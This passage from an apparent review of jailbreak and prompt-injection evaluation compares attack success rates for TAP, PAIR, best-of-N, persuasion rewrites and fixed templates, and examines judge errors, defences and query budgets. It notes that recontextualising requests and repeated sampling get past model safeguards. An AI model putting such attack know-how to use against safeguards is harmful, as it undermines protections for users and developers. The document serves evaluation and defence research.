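| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| GPT-5 Mini with MELON | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a developer could have added a useless defence, run the fixed test and reported a perfect score. The search is more informative, and it gave some evidence that defences help. Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. With 80 scenarios, that drop is larger than sampling error would explain, although the search's results vary a lot between runs. PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini 2.5 Pro,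 but it also reduced the model's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%.

One objection is that it is harsh to call a defence "broken" after a single success in 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest in which more than 500 people attacked many of the same defences for $20,000 in prizes. In the one scenario that tested MELON, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without the defence, and 0.4% succeeded with it. That would be a serious obstacle for an attacker who gets only one chance. MELON helped some other models less, and for GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting, the success rate rose slightly with the defence, from 1.9% to 2.4%.

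Adaptive searches can also make safeguards look stronger than they are. The contest and the automated search shared 29 scenarios. The search broke 20 of them (69%), while the contestants together broke all 29. A developer who relied on the search alone would have passed nine scenarios that people could break.

Part of the contestants' advantage was breadth. Hundreds of people searched independently, whereas the program ran once per scenario and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, one broke 75% and the other two did worse than the program. Nasr and colleagues expect running several searches in parallel to help more than running one for longer.

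They conclude that a test can show that a defence is broken but can't prove that it is robust. A developer can report at most that a serious attempt to break it failed, and the strength of that evidence depends on how capable the attacker was.

### A result about two models

Panfilov and colleagues measured how much the attacker's ability matters. They first retrained 22 attacker models to stop them refusing to take part. They then paired these with 29 targets, for more than 600 combinations, and tested each on 50 HarmBench goals. Each attack had up to 25 tries per goal, and a separate judge counted the successes afterwards. For each pair, they kept the result of the most successful attack.

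As a measure of ability they used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Models with higher scores were better attackers and, with some exceptions, harder targets. Success fell off quickly once the target scored higher than the attacker. To describe this, they first define the capability gap as

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

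The gap is zero when the two models have equal scores and negative when the target is more capable. They then fit a line for each target. The median line is

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

where ASR is counted per goal. Here is what that line predicts for an attacker that scores 62%, about the level of the best one in the study.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted ASR per goal |
|---|---|
| 40% | 68% |
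| 62% | 31% |
| 75% | 14% |
| 85% | 5% |

The attacker and the number of tries are the same in every row. Because the rate from iterative probing depends on both the attacker and the target, a low rate may mean that the target has good safeguards, or only that the attacker model was too weak for it.

This also weakens one of the main complaints about fixed prompts, that they go stale, because attacker models go stale too. If a tester uses the same attacker model on each new release, the success rate will tend to fall as the releases become more capable, even if developers have done no extra safety work. Switching to a stronger attacker model solves that problem but makes new results hard to compare with old ones.

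The line is only a rough guide. Four early Llama models resisted far better than their scores would predict, probably because of how Meta trained them, and Panfilov and colleagues left the worst-fitting ones out of the median. MMLU-Pro doesn't measure skill at jailbreaking, so a weak model trained specially in attacks could do better than the line predicts. The line might therefore underestimate attacks like the one Nasr and colleagues used, which trains its attacker model as it goes.

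Panfilov and colleagues also use the line to forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. They assume a person would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro and would fit a curve derived from language models, which is a lot to assume. The contestants who broke all 29 scenarios are evidence against an early decline, although they were working on prompt injection.

The TAP results are the most striking mismatch. The attacker model in those tests, Vicuna-13B, scores only about 25% on MMLU-Pro, and the target, GPT-4o, is far more capable. The median line would predict almost no successes for such a pair, yet TAP succeeded on 94% of its goals. The two studies used different goals and judges, and Panfilov and colleagues also gave every target an extra safety instruction and allowed fewer queries. Any of these differences could explain part of the discrepancy, but the published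 rates alone don't show how much each contributed.

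## The case that the success rates cannot be compared

TAP's 94% success rate on GPT-4o conflicts with Panfilov and colleagues' prediction. This conflict is an example of the problem raised by Chouldechova and colleagues, who ask when a difference between two success rates is evidence about the attacks or the models, and not just about the tests.

### What a success rate estimates

A success rate is an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the quantity it estimates depends on which replies count as harmful, the wider population of harmful requests, or goals, that the test's list represents, and the conditions of attack, such as the attacker's access, information and resources. It also depends on how the tester combines several tries at a goal into one result.

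Comparing two success rates makes sense only if both estimate the same kind of quantity, a condition Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. Each test must also measure its quantity accurately, which they call measurement validity.

They explain conceptual coherence and measurement validity with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. Those numbers describe only the patients in the trial. To call the new treatment better, the researchers must generalise to other patients and defend three-year survival as a measure of "better", given side effects and cost. Now suppose the researchers had counted survivors after two years in the new group and after three years in the other. That comparison would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients took part, because more people survive two years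 than three on any treatment. If the researchers had followed both groups for three years but, in one group only, recorded patients they had lost touch with as alive, the comparison would lack measurement validity.

### One reply against the best of 392

Chouldechova and colleagues found the equivalent of the two-year and three-year mix-up in a well-known jailbreak paper. That paper introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation and reported that it succeeded on 89% of goals on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG.

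Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the target picks its words. It was tested with 49 settings and eight replies under each, or 392 replies per request. A scoring model chose the most promising reply, and a judge decided whether it succeeded. GCG was run for 500 steps of optimisation, and one reply to its final prompt was judged. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 independent replies 98% of the time, so the gap between Generation Exploitation's 89% and GCG's 31% doesn't show which attack is better. A fairer test would also have judged replies to 392 of the prompts that GCG produced during optimisation.

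Chouldechova and colleagues then collected 49 replies to each of 100 requests under every setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 rose with temperature.

Two settings can be equally safe when someone asks once but very different when someone keeps asking. Suppose that under one setting, a fifth of the goals always succeed and the rest never do. A single reply succeeds 20% of the time, and so does the best of 49. Suppose that under the other, every goal has a 20% chance of success on each reply. A single reply still succeeds 20% of the time, but the best of 49 succeeds on practically every goal.

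Sending unchanged requests repeatedly can therefore succeed about as often as elaborate attacks. An earlier study compared 17 jailbreak methods on 160 requests, counting the best of about 50 tries, and reported 88% for the strongest method on Llama 2 7B. Most of the others scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests unchanged, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. They used a different judge, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable either.

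### Whether the goals are harmful, and equally hard

Repetition may not fully explain that 83%, because some of the 160 requests are barely harmful. The earlier study reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the political activities category. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the category's ten requests against OpenAI's usage policy. They found one request that a model would clearly violate the policy by fulfilling, two that it clearly would not, and seven that were borderline. Several only ask whether the model can do something, so a model that answers yes and asks for details might count as jailbroken.

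Comparisons between subjects have a related weakness. If the fraud requests in a benchmark are blunt and the cyberattack requests are subtle, a model may seem weaker on one subject only because the test was harder there. This affects one of the arguments for broad scanning, because the gap between misinformation and privacy in the 20-model study could partly reflect differences in the difficulty of the requests, which a wide scan doesn't correct for.

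### Three judges and eight attacks

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) with 50 goals, and judged the results in three ways. Keyword matching counts a reply as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. A trained classifier gives each reply a risk score. A language model, Qwen3-30B, is instructed to check for a refusal and rate how specific and convincing the answer is.

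The table gives the share of goals each judge counted as broken for five of the attacks and for unchanged requests, averaged over the three models.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Iterative rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception, a fixed template | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
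| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Unchanged request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translating requests into low-resource languages, which have little text for a model to learn from, ranked first of the eight attacks by keyword matching and last by the model judge. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's replies to the translated requests, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a reply contains no refusal phrase and no harmful help.

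The model judge is not always the strictest. It accepted replies to DeepInception on 37.3% of goals, while the classifier accepted none. The judges may be applying different criteria, making different mistakes, or both. Only human labels for the individual replies could separate these explanations, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't have them.

The rows for PAIR and PAP are directly relevant to the choice between probing and scanning, because PAIR uses feedback and PAP doesn't. PAIR has a much higher success rate by keyword matching and by the classifier, but PAP has a much higher one by the model judge. Neither ranking is good evidence, because PAIR could collect nine replies per goal and PAP only five, and the judge, Qwen3-30B, also wrote PAP's prompts and guided PAIR's search. On Vicuna, the judge counted PAP as successful on all 50 goals, while the classifier counted it as successful on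 nine.

### A ranking that reversed

In a follow-up test on Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues kept the same model judge but changed the number of tries for two of the attacks. The original test allowed the iterative rewriting attack five separate searches of up to five rounds each, and the DeepInception template one reply. Rewriting succeeded on 64% of goals and the template on 32%. The follow-up allowed rewriting one search of up to five rounds, and the template five replies. This reversed their order, with rewriting succeeding on 16% of goals and the template on 66%.

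The change to rewriting left the search with fewer replies to work with and one starting point instead of five, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. A rough calculation suggests that the number of searches could explain most of the difference. If one search breaks 16% of goals, five independent searches with the same chance would break 1 − 0.84^5, or 58%, which is close to the original 64%. With 50 goals, both gaps are larger than sampling error would explain. However, Nguyen and colleagues ran each version only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

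They also sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2-7B unchanged, 100 times, at the default temperature of a popular program for running models. With one reply per request, none of the judges had counted any successes. With 100 replies, keyword matching counted at least one success for every request, the classifier for 80% of them and the model judge for 50%. One of the researchers read the replies without fixed criteria and estimated the figure at about 42%. If that estimate is roughly right, repetition exposed real failures that a single refusal would have hidden, but more than half of the successes counted by keyword matching were false.

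### How many tries magnify judge error

A judge that makes few mistakes on single replies can make many on whole goals. Suppose it wrongly accepts a share f of the failed replies, and its mistakes are independent. By the same formula as for repeated tries, the chance of at least one false success in K failed replies is

1 − (1 − f)^K

With f = 1% and 100 replies, this comes to 63%. A model that never gave a harmful answer would appear broken on almost two thirds of goals.

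| False positives per failed reply | 1 reply per goal | 20 replies per goal | 100 replies per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 2.3% | 2.3% | 37% | 90% |
| 3.9% | 3.9% | 55% | 98% |

A judge's false positives distort comparisons between a scan and a search, even if both use the same judge. If the judge wrongly marks 2.3% of failed replies as successes, a scan with one reply per goal would overstate success by at most 2.3 points, while a search with 20 replies per goal could have a measured success rate of 37% without a single real success.

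The two highest rates in the table come from tests of real judges. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judging with human labels on 600 replies and found 2.3% false positives. For the two models easiest to jailbreak, they labelled equal numbers of replies that the judge had accepted and rejected. Accepted replies are much rarer in most scans, so the false-positive rate in practice is probably lower. Yujie Mu tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. The best judge wrongly accepted 5.8% of the failures in the first set and 3.9% in the second. The second set contained no outright refusals, which are the easiest replies to judge.

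The formula also assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. A judge that misclassifies one reply to a goal will probably misclassify similar replies to that goal, so false successes affect fewer goals than the table implies, and its figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

Still, the effect appears in real tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies that an automated judge had already accepted as harmful. On a balanced selection of these, four other judges did little better than chance. The attack most affected was best-of-N, a form of repeated sampling that makes small random changes to the prompt. In this study it could make up to 10,000 attempts per goal. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before correction for judge error and the lowest afterwards. The correction multiplies the success rate by the share of accepted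 replies that are really harmful. This is crude because a goal with several accepted replies is more likely to have been truly achieved than a goal with one.

False positives can also hide real successes. Many searches stop at the first reply that the judge accepts, so a false positive ends the search before it finds a real jailbreak. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes rejecting replies of 50 words or fewer, and replies that mostly restated the request, to keep the search from stopping too early. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several accepted replies per goal.

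### How far better design helps

All of these faults can be avoided. A tester can give two attacks the same goals and the same number of queries, and use a judge that played no part in either search. He et al. did most of this for 11 attacks, with up to 100 queries per goal and one judge for the final count.

Their results also show that the better attack can depend on the query budget, even when both attacks get the same one. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP broke 60.5% of goals within five queries and best-of-N broke 43.5%, but within 100 queries best-of-N had reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%. He and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole curve of success rate against queries. Judge error could explain part of the reversal, because false successes accumulate with more queries and best-of-N has been especially prone to them. Equal query counts also don't mean equal effort, since TAP has to call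 an attacker model as well. Conversations with several turns need their own rule for counting queries.

The tester also has to choose each attack's settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran PAIR on Mistral-7B with nine combinations of attacker instructions and number of rounds. The best combination broke 69% of 100 goals and the average was 39.7%, but 88% of goals broke under at least one combination. They conclude that different instructions break different goals, though extra tries are a simpler explanation. With three rounds each, the three sets of instructions broke 53%, 55% and 69% of goals, and three independent attacks with those rates would together break about 93%. Either way, readers of a paper that reported only the 69% could not tell whether it was typical.

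Using the same judge throughout doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a judge can make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which jailbreaks succeed on half of the goals for each of two models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. The reported success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge recognizes 76% of the real successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes on the first model, but recognizes 90% and miscounts 30% on the second. They also cite a published test in which the success rates were 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one judge, and 64% and 36% with another.

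If the tester knows how often the judge errs, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for correcting the reported rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (specificity + sensitivity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of failures that it rejects. The formula gives the correct rate of 50% for both models in the example. But if the tester measured the judge's errors only on the first model and used them for the second, the second model's corrected rate would be 73%, further from the true 50% than the original 60%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable with a weak judge, because the formula's denominator approaches zero. Error rates measured on single replies also can't directly correct a success rate based on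 the best of many replies. To correct that rate, the tester has to check the judge's final verdicts on whole goals.

A panel of judges, such as the five in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, should remove mistakes that only one or two judges make, but it helps less with mistakes that the judges share. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were sometimes almost unanimous and consistently wrong, so a panel's verdicts still need to be checked against human judgments.

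Better design helps new tests more than old ones because, as Chouldechova and colleagues note, published rates often can't be corrected afterwards unless the testers kept detailed records. Some unequal comparisons still support a conclusion. If an attack with one try per goal beats an attack with 20 tries on the same goals and model, the difference in tries can't explain its lead.

### What a comparison must report

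The recommendations of Chouldechova, Nguyen, He, Maple and their colleagues largely overlap. Together they ask anyone who compares success rates to report:

- what counts as a success (no refusal, or useful harmful help), and whether the percentage is of attempts or of goals broken at least once
- the goals themselves, how the testers chose them, and why answering them would be harmful
- the target's version, standing instructions, temperature and limit on reply length
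- the largest number of queries per goal, how many separate searches they cover, and when a search stops
- calls to attacker models and judges, counted separately from calls to the target
- every combination of settings tried, with the average result as well as the best
- the success rate at each number of queries, not only the last
- the result of sending the unchanged request once, and as many times as the attack was allowed
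- the judge's version and instructions, whether it also guided the search, and its error rates against human labels for each model and each attack
- how much the result varies when the testers repeat the whole experiment

Human labelling and repeated runs take the most resources. Most of the other items require little more than keeping records, yet Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. If testers save every prompt and reply in order, other researchers can judge the replies again, cut off every search at the same number of queries and recalculate the rates.

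## Scanning and probing run against the same models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* avoids several problems that make success rates hard to compare. Nicola Franco, who heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran both scanning and probing attacks against the same Anthropic models, took the goals from one list, and had one panel of judges decide every success. Franco concludes that adaptive attacks decisively beat static ones. The results support this for old, fixed templates but not for scanning in general, because on one of the models, an attack that doesn't use any replies did almost as well as the best search.

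### What each attack found

The targets were Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The 7,826 goals fall into 55 subcategories, which range from 28 to 599 goals each. Franco reached the models through a hosted service and saw only the text they returned.

Two of the four attack families, TAP and PAIR, use iterative probing. Franco's TAP was much smaller than the original, with three rounds, three revisions of each prompt, and at most four prompts kept after each round. The other two families use broad scanning. In the persuasion attack (PAP), the attacker model rewrites the goal once, using a strategy that might persuade a person, and sends the result. The static family applies six fixed templates, such as a cipher or a stock role-play, to every goal.

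The rates below are per attempt and count only jailbreaks that at least four of the five judges confirmed. For every family except the static templates, the per-attempt rate is the same as the per-goal rate.

| Attack | Reads replies? | Maximum queries per attempt | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Yes | 24 | 8.52% (667 of 7,826) | 5.02% (393 of 7,826) | 8.75% (685 of 7,826) |
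| PAIR | Yes | 96 | 7.66% (333 of 4,346) | 4.70% (177 of 3,766) | Not run |
| Persuasion | No | 1 | 3.00% (235 of 7,826) | 0.42% (33 of 7,826) | 7.63% (597 of 7,826) |
| Static templates | No | 1 | 0.17% (80 of 46,956) | 0.04% (17 of 46,956) | Not run |

At a rate of 8.5%, the margin of error on 7,826 goals is about 0.6 points, so chance can't explain most of these gaps. The PAIR figures are partial because those runs covered only 38 of the 55 subcategories on Opus 4.8 and 27 on Fable 5.

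The attacks on Opus 4.8 produced 1,315 confirmed successes in total. These could cover from 8.5% to 16.8% of the goals, depending on how often different attacks achieved the same goal. The range is 5.0% to 7.9% for Fable 5 and 8.8% to 16.4% for Fable 5.1, which faced only two of the attacks.

Each model was weakest in a different subcategory. With TAP and persuasion pooled, the worst subcategory was phishing and ransomware for Opus 4.8 (26.7%), misinformation for Fable 5 (21.7%), and psychological manipulation for Fable 5.1 (45.6%). A tester who probed a few goals in depth could easily have missed all three, which is a reason to cover many subjects.

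### Persuasion belongs with the scans

Franco reports that the "adaptive/persuasion families" account for 94% of confirmed jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 and 97% on Fable 5. This grouping combines persuasion with TAP and PAIR. A caption in the paper labels all three feedback-driven but also describes persuasion as using no feedback. If only TAP and PAIR count as adaptive, their share is 76% on Opus 4.8 and 92% on Fable 5. On Fable 5.1, where persuasion and TAP were the only attacks, TAP produced 53%.

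Persuasion broke more goals than TAP in three of the ten harm categories on Fable 5.1. In the criminal and economic category it broke 160 goals to TAP's 115, and in each of the other two it led by one goal. But on Fable 5, TAP broke about twelve times as many goals as persuasion.

In TAP, PAIR and persuasion, which all have higher success rates, a language model writes a new prompt for each goal. The static family applies the same few templates to every goal, and developers have had plenty of time to train against those. Comparing TAP's 8.52% with the templates' 0.17% therefore doesn't separate the effect of using a new prompt from the effect of reading earlier replies. Franco observes that the surviving jailbreaks work by putting a request in a different context, and that disguising its text no longer helps. An attacker model can write a new context without having seen any refusals.

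The two rates also have different denominators. Counted per goal, the templates' rate on Opus 4.8 could be as high as 1.0%, which would reduce TAP's lead from fifty times the templates' rate to about eight times. On Fable 5, the 17 successes cover at most 0.2% of the goals. By either measure, the templates were the weakest attack on both models, even with six tries at each goal.

### Most of TAP's early successes used no feedback

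TAP's attacker writes its first prompts before seeing any reply, so a success in the first round owes nothing to feedback.

Franco finds that the first round produced 247 of TAP's 477 successes on Fable 5 (52%) and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1 (54%). PAIR's successes on Opus 4.8 were slightly more spread out but still concentrated in the first two rounds. Franco infers from this that extra rounds help the attacker little. More than half of the TAP successes in these counts therefore came from what was effectively a small scan of up to three new prompts per goal.

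That allows a comparison of two attacks that used no feedback. On Fable 5.1, TAP's first round broke 364 goals with up to three prompts each, while persuasion broke 597 with one prompt each. On Fable 5, TAP's first round broke 247 goals and persuasion broke 33, and up to two extra tries per goal don't easily explain a gap that large. So even without feedback, the kind of prompt the attacker model writes can make a big difference, and which kind works better depends on the target.

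The second and third rounds added 230 successes on Fable 5 and 306 on Fable 5.1. They allowed up to 21 more queries per goal, seven times as many as the first round, but covered only the goals on which the first round had failed. Feedback may have helped with those harder goals, but more tries would have helped too, and Franco didn't test blind repetition with the same number of queries.

These counts by round don't match the panel's totals. They add up to 477 TAP successes on Fable 5 and 670 on Fable 5.1, but the panel confirmed 393 and 685. Because one sum is too high and the other too low, a single difference in the judging rule can't easily explain both. If all 84 surplus successes on Fable 5 came from the first round, that round's share of the confirmed successes would be 41% instead of 52%.

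### Success per query

An attempt with TAP can require far more queries than an attempt with persuasion. With Franco's settings, TAP sends up to 3 prompts in the first round. It revises each of them three times, giving up to 9 in the second round. It then keeps the best four and revises each three times, for up to 12 more. The maximum is therefore 24 queries per goal, but TAP sends fewer when it drops off-topic prompts.

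The confirmed counts show how few queries TAP would need to use to match persuasion's successes per query:

| Target | TAP successes | Persuasion successes | Average TAP queries per goal at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 667 | 235 | 2.8 |
| Fable 5 | 393 | 33 | 11.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 685 | 597 | 1.1 |

Persuasion almost certainly did better per query than TAP on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1. Most TAP searches failed, and a failed search normally goes through all three rounds, so TAP is very unlikely to have averaged fewer than 2.8 queries per search.

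The result for Fable 5 is less clear. If TAP came close to its limit of 24 queries per goal, persuasion led there as well. But when Mehrotra and colleagues ran the original TAP on Llama-2, where nearly every search failed, it used only about a fifth of its maximum. At the same proportion, TAP would have used about 5 queries per goal on Fable 5 and led by a wide margin.

Franco sent only one persuasive rewrite per goal, so the study can't show where persuasion would level off with more attempts. The first rewrite may succeed on the easy goals and later ones may keep failing on the rest, so persuasion might never break as many goals as TAP, despite its high yield per query.

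### What the panel removed

The share of flagged successes that the panel rejected varied widely between attacks. The fast scorer had flagged these successes during the attacks. Dividing each attack's confirmed rate by the share of its flagged successes that the panel confirmed gives the rate Franco would have reported from the scorer alone.

| Target and attack | Rate before the panel | Share that survived | Confirmed rate |
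|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, PAIR | 49% | 15.5% | 7.7% |
| Opus 4.8, TAP | 16% | 54.4% | 8.5% |
| Opus 4.8, persuasion | 5.4% | 55.2% | 3.0% |
| Fable 5, PAIR | 16% | 29.6% | 4.7% |
| Fable 5, TAP | 8.4% | 59.9% | 5.0% |
| Fable 5, persuasion | 0.8% | 54.1% | 0.4% |
| Fable 5.1, TAP | 9.3% | 93.8% | 8.8% |
| Fable 5.1, persuasion | 10.6% | 71.8% | 7.6% |

Without the panel's review, PAIR would have appeared nine times as successful as persuasion and three times as successful as TAP on Opus 4.8. After the review, it is two and a half times as successful as persuasion and slightly less successful than TAP. On Fable 5.1, the review moves persuasion from ahead of TAP to behind it.

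The scorer could have produced PAIR's 49% even with a low error rate per reply. It flagged about 2,150 of the 4,346 goals, and the panel rejected about 1,800 of those. PAIR gave it up to 96 replies to judge on each goal. If the scorer's mistakes were independent, wrongly accepting about 0.6% of those replies would explain that many false alarms. By comparison, about 2.4% of persuasion's single replies were false alarms.

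False alarms probably also reduced PAIR's real successes, because a search stops once the scorer flags a reply. PAIR seems to have stopped on a false alarm for about 42% of the Opus 4.8 goals. If it had kept searching and found real jailbreaks for a tenth of those, its confirmed rate would have been about 12%, well above TAP's. The panel could only remove false successes from the results, not resume the searches that had stopped early. It also never saw replies that the scorer hadn't flagged, so the confirmed rates leave out any real jailbreaks among them.

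The templates' failure doesn't depend on the panel's judgments. Franco's judges reviewed 6,840 flagged attempts in all, and the eight rows in the table account for all but about 160 of them. Even if all 160 had been real jailbreaks, the templates would have succeeded on less than 0.2% of their 93,912 attempts.

How strict the panel is also affects which model looks safest. Four of its members accepted between 58% and 67% of the flagged replies, while Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 20%. Whenever Gemini rejects a reply, all four of the others have to accept it. With TAP and persuasion pooled, Fable 5 has the lowest success rate under every voting rule, but the other two models change places:

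| Target | One vote needed | Three votes | Four votes | All five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

The relative gap between the two Fable models grows from 2.2 times to 5.0 times as the rule gets stricter. Franco sees this as a sign that the replies from Fable 5.1 really were harmful. A difference in scoring could also explain it. The attacker model did its own scoring for TAP on Fable 5.1, while Qwen3.7 Max scored the TAP runs on the other two targets. A stricter scorer lets a search continue past weak replies, so the replies that reach the panel are more clearly harmful. The 93.8% survival rate for the TAP runs on Fable 5.1 is consistent with this explanation.

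### PAIR and TAP on the same goals

PAIR's slightly lower rates can't be compared directly with TAP's because the two attacks faced different sets of goals. A bug halted the PAIR run on Fable 5 after it had covered 3,766 goals, almost all of those in five harm categories. PAIR succeeded on 177 of these goals (4.7%), TAP on at most 151 (4.0%), and persuasion on at most 18. The gap between PAIR and TAP is within the margin of error of about 0.9 points, so neither method is clearly better on these goals.

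The results on Opus 4.8 are similar. The published counts imply that PAIR fully covered four categories, which together had about 2,750 goals. Of these, PAIR broke 250, TAP 233 and persuasion 98. PAIR's lead over TAP came entirely from cybersecurity, where it broke 134 goals to TAP's 83. PAIR never ran on child safety, where TAP did best on this model.

These matched counts are better evidence for probing than the headline table. On both models, two separate search methods succeeded on more than twice as many goals as persuasion did, and on Fable 5 the difference was much larger. However, PAIR could use up to 96 queries per goal and TAP up to 24.

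### Success among answered prompts

Targets sometimes returned an empty reply, which can't count as harmful, so Franco recalculated the success rates without those attempts.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that drew a reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP successes among those | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion successes among those | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

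For TAP, the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 nearly disappears. Franco concludes that Fable 5 did better under search mostly because it declined to engage. For persuasion, the models remain far apart, which Franco considers the most important finding of the comparison. A tester who wanted to rank these three models would therefore have learned more from the one-shot scan than from the search.

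The recalculated rates could mislead for two reasons. First, an attacker gets nothing from an empty reply, so declining to answer is a form of protection, and the original rates measure risk better. Second, the three models answered different prompts. If Fable 5 returned nothing for the requests its safeguards recognised most easily, the ones it did answer may have been harder to recognise as harmful than the larger set Opus 4.8 answered.

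Another possible difficulty is that some of the answers in the Fable 5 tests came from Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to Opus 4.8 to answer. Cybersecurity is one of the areas the safeguards are meant to protect, but Opus 4.8 probably didn't answer many of those queries, because TAP succeeded on 11.4% of the cybersecurity goals against Opus 4.8 and only 0.6% against Fable 5. The hosted service may have returned nothing when a query triggered the safeguards.

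### A different attacker for Fable 5.1

Franco added Fable 5.1 in a later round of testing, with a newer attacker model (Qwen3.8-27B instead of Qwen3-32B). Panfilov and colleagues found that a more capable attacker breaks more goals on the same target. Persuasion's success rate rose from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on Fable 5.1, which could be partly because the newer attacker writes more persuasively.

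Franco gives three reasons to think the attacker explains only part of the change. A stronger attacker should help all attacks about equally, but persuasion improved far more than TAP. A stronger attacker also shouldn't lower the success rate in any category, yet TAP's rate on child safety fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Finally, the two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family.

The child safety result is the best of these arguments, since it is hard to explain without a real change in the target. The first is weaker because a better writer could well help persuasion more than it helps TAP. Persuasion depends on a single prompt, whereas TAP can make up for a poor prompt with more tries. Similar size is also limited evidence of similar ability when one model is newer. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done so.

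This problem affects comparisons between models more than comparisons between attacks. Persuasion and TAP used the same attacker on Fable 5.1, so the attacker's ability alone can't explain why persuasion came so close to TAP. But the two attacks used different scorers.

### Other limits, and newer models

Nobody has checked a large sample of the persuasion, TAP or PAIR results by hand. Franco read a small random sample of persuasion successes on Fable 5.1 that all five judges had accepted. Roughly a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing but then gave the harmful content. Franco agrees with the judges that these are jailbreaks and warns that anyone who checks only the opening lines will misjudge them.

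Some statements in the paper contradict its tables. The paper describes persuasion as the most effective attack on Fable 5.1, but TAP has a higher rate in the tables. It also reports a difference of exactly zero between the two Fable models under TAP among answered prompts, but their rates in the table are 9.74% and 12.07%. The tables are the safer source because their counts match their percentages.

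The targets have also changed. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned to the market on 1 July 2026 with a new classifier. If Franco's first round took place before then, its results apply to safeguards that Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic also adjusted its safety interventions for Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), which may be one reason that model answered more of the prompts.

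Anthropic has since announced newer Claude models in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (22 September 2026) and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026). The results changed so much between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 that a tester would have to run both kinds of attack again to know how the newer models compare.

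## Whether feedback beats simply trying again

In Franco's matched counts, PAIR and TAP broke more than twice as many goals as the one-shot persuasion attack, but they also had many more queries per goal. To find out whether using the replies helped, a tester needs to compare each attack with a version that has the same number of tries but doesn't use the replies.

The simplest version without feedback repeats the attack's first round. The attacker model writes a new opening prompt each time, without seeing the results of earlier ones. This is a better baseline for measuring feedback than resending the unchanged request. The attacker's opening prompt is already a rewrite of the request, so a search that beats the unchanged request may do so because of the rewriting rather than the feedback. If both versions start from the same kind of rewrite, they differ only in their use of earlier results.

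### A test at Google DeepMind

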